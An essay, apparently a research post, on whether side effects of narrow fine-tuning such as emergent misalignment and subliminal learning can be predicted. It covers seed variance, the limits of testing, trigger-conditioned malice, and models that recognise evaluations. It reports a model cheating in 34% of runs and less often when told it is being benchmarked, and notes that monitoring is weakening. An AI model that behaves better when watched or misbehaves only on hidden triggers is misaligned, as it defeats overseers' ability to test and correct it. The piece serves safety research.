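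Chance may matter less when the training data is stronger. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o with three seeds on each of their datasets, and all the incorrect-advice datasets caused a similar degree of misalignment. Changing the learning schedule also made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. I suspect seeds matter most when a model is close to the point where misalignment begins, as the open models trained on insecure code may have been.

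Kitkana and Arora measured variation best, because they ran their digit networks with 100 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, and even the worst run was well above the 10% expected from guessing. Nobody could have predicted one run's accuracy closely without its seed, but "well above chance, probably between 35% and 75%" would have been a good forecast. The seed also changed the noise images in these experiments, and the choice of data can matter more than the randomness of training. Nief and colleagues found that the seed for generating the number lists influenced subliminal learning much more than the seed for training.

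A developer who tests the model it will release can measure what that one set of weights does. Seed variation is a bigger problem for people who rely on published results, because their own runs may turn out differently.

### Behaviors that nobody tests

A developer can train a copy of the model and test it thoroughly, but the tests can cover almost none of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens.

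Testing can put a likely upper limit on how often a model gives bad answers. If a model gives no bad answers to n prompts drawn independently from real use, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean answers, the rate is probably below 0.1%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still give up to 1,000 bad answers a day, but more clean answers in testing would lower that limit.

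The limit holds only for prompts like those in the sample and for faults the grader checks for. A model that becomes malicious when a prompt contains a particular tag, or when the conversation turns to fishing, can pass a large test that contains neither. The EMERGE results show that models with the same overall misalignment rate can differ widely in which behaviors have changed. Training another copy doesn't help with either problem, because the copy has the same untested behaviors.

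In subliminal learning experiments, researchers normally check only whether the student has picked up the teacher's own trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) instead measured how a teacher's favorite color affected the student's preference for each of 30 colors. Training often raised the probability of related colors as well, which a test for the teacher's color alone would have missed. Measuring every combination of teacher and student traits works for 30 colors, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can behave.

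Examining a model's activations could narrow the search for side effects. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their method using only activations on the fine-tuning data, without any questions designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 latents whose activation had increased most. A researcher who read the descriptions of those 100 might have thought to test for malice. The next step is to find which of the latents affect behavior, but Wang and colleagues don't know how well that would work without a test that already shows the misalignment.

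### Models that recognize a test

Even when developers test a behavior, the results predict ordinary use less well if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to an account of the study by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

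peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a simple experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a task that tempted the model to cheat, it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and it covers only one task.

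Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

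A developer therefore can't fix the problem by adding a constant to every test score. Side effects are even harder to measure, because fine-tuning might change how often the model recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. Before fine-tuning it recognizes 20% of tests, and afterwards 80%. Its measured misbehavior falls from 8% to 2%, which looks like a successful correction, but its behavior in real use hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and none of these studies measured recognition before and after narrow fine-tuning.

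Developers know about the problem but haven't measured it well. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers with interpretability tools judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that misalignment which appears only in some contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

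This weakens one of the best arguments for predictability, that a developer can train a copy of the model and test it. The test shows how the copy behaves during testing, but the developer wants to know how the model will behave elsewhere. Internal measurements may help, since a latent can be active even when the model's behavior doesn't show it, but researchers would have to check that the latent's activation doesn't also change when the model recognizes a test.

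### Changes that have no human name

People might also fail to predict a side effect because they have no concept for what changed. Some evidence supports this. Most of the features that changed during harmful fine-tuning in Vetter and colleagues' models had no apparent connection to alignment. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the system prompt during both training and testing raised the share of answers about wolves from 22.0% to 75.8% at LoRA rank 16. It's hard to think of a human concept that would have led anyone to expect this increase.

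But a forecast can work without human concepts. Zhang and colleagues' regression used random directions, which have no human meaning, and still partly predicted the models' scores. The gradient formula likewise predicts the change in any answer a researcher writes down, without identifying the features responsible. Human concepts matter when researchers decide which answers to write down. So if a model's features don't match our concepts, the main problem is that we won't know what to test.

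It is unclear how serious the mismatch is. The toxic persona and honesty directions show that some important variables correspond to familiar ideas, but researchers find such variables partly because they look for them. A fairer check would be to rank all the internal changes from a fine-tuning run by how much they affect behavior, then have people predict the effect of each from its description alone. If people did no better than chance on the changes that matter most, that would be strong evidence that our concepts are a poor guide to side effects.

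### What would change the answer

The best argument that side effects are unpredictable in principle is that a model could pass any finite set of tests, however well designed, and still misbehave on some other prompt. Narrow fine-tuning is known to produce models that misbehave only in particular contexts. But the argument doesn't show that such surprises are common, and it applies just as much to models that nobody has fine-tuned. It would be much weaker if a method could predict a new dataset's side effects from the model's original weights, including effects nobody had thought of, and broad testing repeatedly found very few that the method had missed.

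The best argument that side effects are unpredictable only with current tools is that the outcome is fixed in advance and crude measurements already predict part of it. One of these measurements uses only the gradient from the first training step, and Zhang and colleagues used random directions. Better measurements should predict more, particularly if a few shared variables account for most of the change. This view would be hard to defend if forecasts stopped improving as tools got better, or if they worked only on the datasets and models used to develop them.

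Researchers could separate the limits of current tools from the effects of chance by training many copies of a model on the same data with different seeds and measuring how far each copy shifts on the same set of questions. If the seed adds independent noise, the correlation between two copies is the largest share of the variance that any forecast made without the seed can explain. If that correlation is 0.8, a forecast that explains 60% of the variance could improve by 20 percentage points with better tools, and the remaining 20% of the variance depends on the seed. If the correlation is 0.6, better tools could not improve the same forecast. None of the studies of emergent misalignment discussed here trained enough copies of a language model to estimate this limit.
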